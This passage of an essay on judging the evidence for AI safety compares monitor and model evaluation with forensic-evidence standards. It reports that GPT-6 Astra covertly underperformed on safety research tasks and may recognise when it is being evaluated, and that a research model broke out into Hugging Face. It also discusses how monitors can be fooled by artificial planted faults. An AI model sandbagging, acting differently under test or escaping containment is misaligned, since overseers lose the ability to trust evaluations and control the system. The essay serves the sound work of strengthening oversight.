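A good study of fingerprint examiners stays useful for years because fingerprints do not change, but a study of an AI model can go out of date within months. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eleven weeks later. Blockport reports that OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment at least every six months, and sooner if a model's capabilities change. The second condition will usually be the one that triggers a new assessment. Retesting a monitor is much cheaper than retesting people, since a company can keep a bank of 300 faulty logs and run a new monitor on all of them overnight. It would have to keep the bank secret and refresh it, or developers would end up training their monitors to pass.

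A more serious difference is that a model may recognise a test. Forensic examiners can do this too, but they haven't been trained on millions of tests. OpenAI now cautions in Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider it alongside evidence that the model recognises when it is being evaluated. Using recorded logs avoids part of this problem, because the agent has already acted and cannot adjust its behaviour to the test. The monitor might still recognise a planted fault as artificial. Testers can check by asking people, or another model, to pick out the planted faults from a set that includes real ones. If they can do so easily, the catch rate probably overstates how well the monitor detects real faults.

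Planted faults also cover only what the tester thought of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses evidence that Astra silently did worse work when the task was safety research. He notes that checking for this had seemed "rather silly and paranoid", and researchers found it only because some of them had looked anyway. Suppose 80 per cent of the real faults resemble the planted ones, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the rest. Its true catch rate is

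$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 78\%,$$

and no number of further tests with the familiar faults would reveal the gap. A partial remedy is to have a separate team plant kinds of fault that the monitor's developers have never seen. The drop in the catch rate gives some idea of how the monitor will cope with surprises, though people who invent faults may all overlook the same ones.

An overseer also has to decide before the harm occurs, whereas a court judges something that has already happened. A court can wait for a better study or exclude the evidence and decide the case on the rest, and an appeal court can correct some of its mistakes. An overseer's mistakes sometimes cannot be corrected. "More likely than not" is also far too low a standard for releasing a system that could do serious damage. A 60 per cent chance that a face match is reliable may be enough to let a jury hear about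 it, but a 60 per cent chance that a model is safe is not enough to justify releasing it.

Staged deployment repairs some of this, because each stage supplies real cases for judging the next. If a model completes $N$ tasks without a serious fault, the $3/n$ rule puts the fault rate below $3/N$. If the next stage has $k$ times as many tasks, the expected number of serious faults is at most

$$kN \times \frac{3}{N} = 3k.$$

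Doubling the number of tasks therefore risks up to 6 serious faults, and going straight from 30,000 tasks by staff to 10 million by the public risks up to 1,000. A developer can size each step by how many faults it could tolerate and undo. The calculation assumes that the new tasks resemble the old ones, which is doubtful when a model moves from helpful employees to a public that includes people trying to misuse it. The calculation also does not help with faults that are unacceptable even once.

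Staged release also can't prevent harm that occurs before the first stage. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still in research, and OpenAI had no plans to release it. At that point there is no record of safe use to rely on, so the safety case has to rest mostly on containment. Testers can measure containment in advance by trying to break out. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models attempt this continually, which is sensible as long as someone else also tests the containment.
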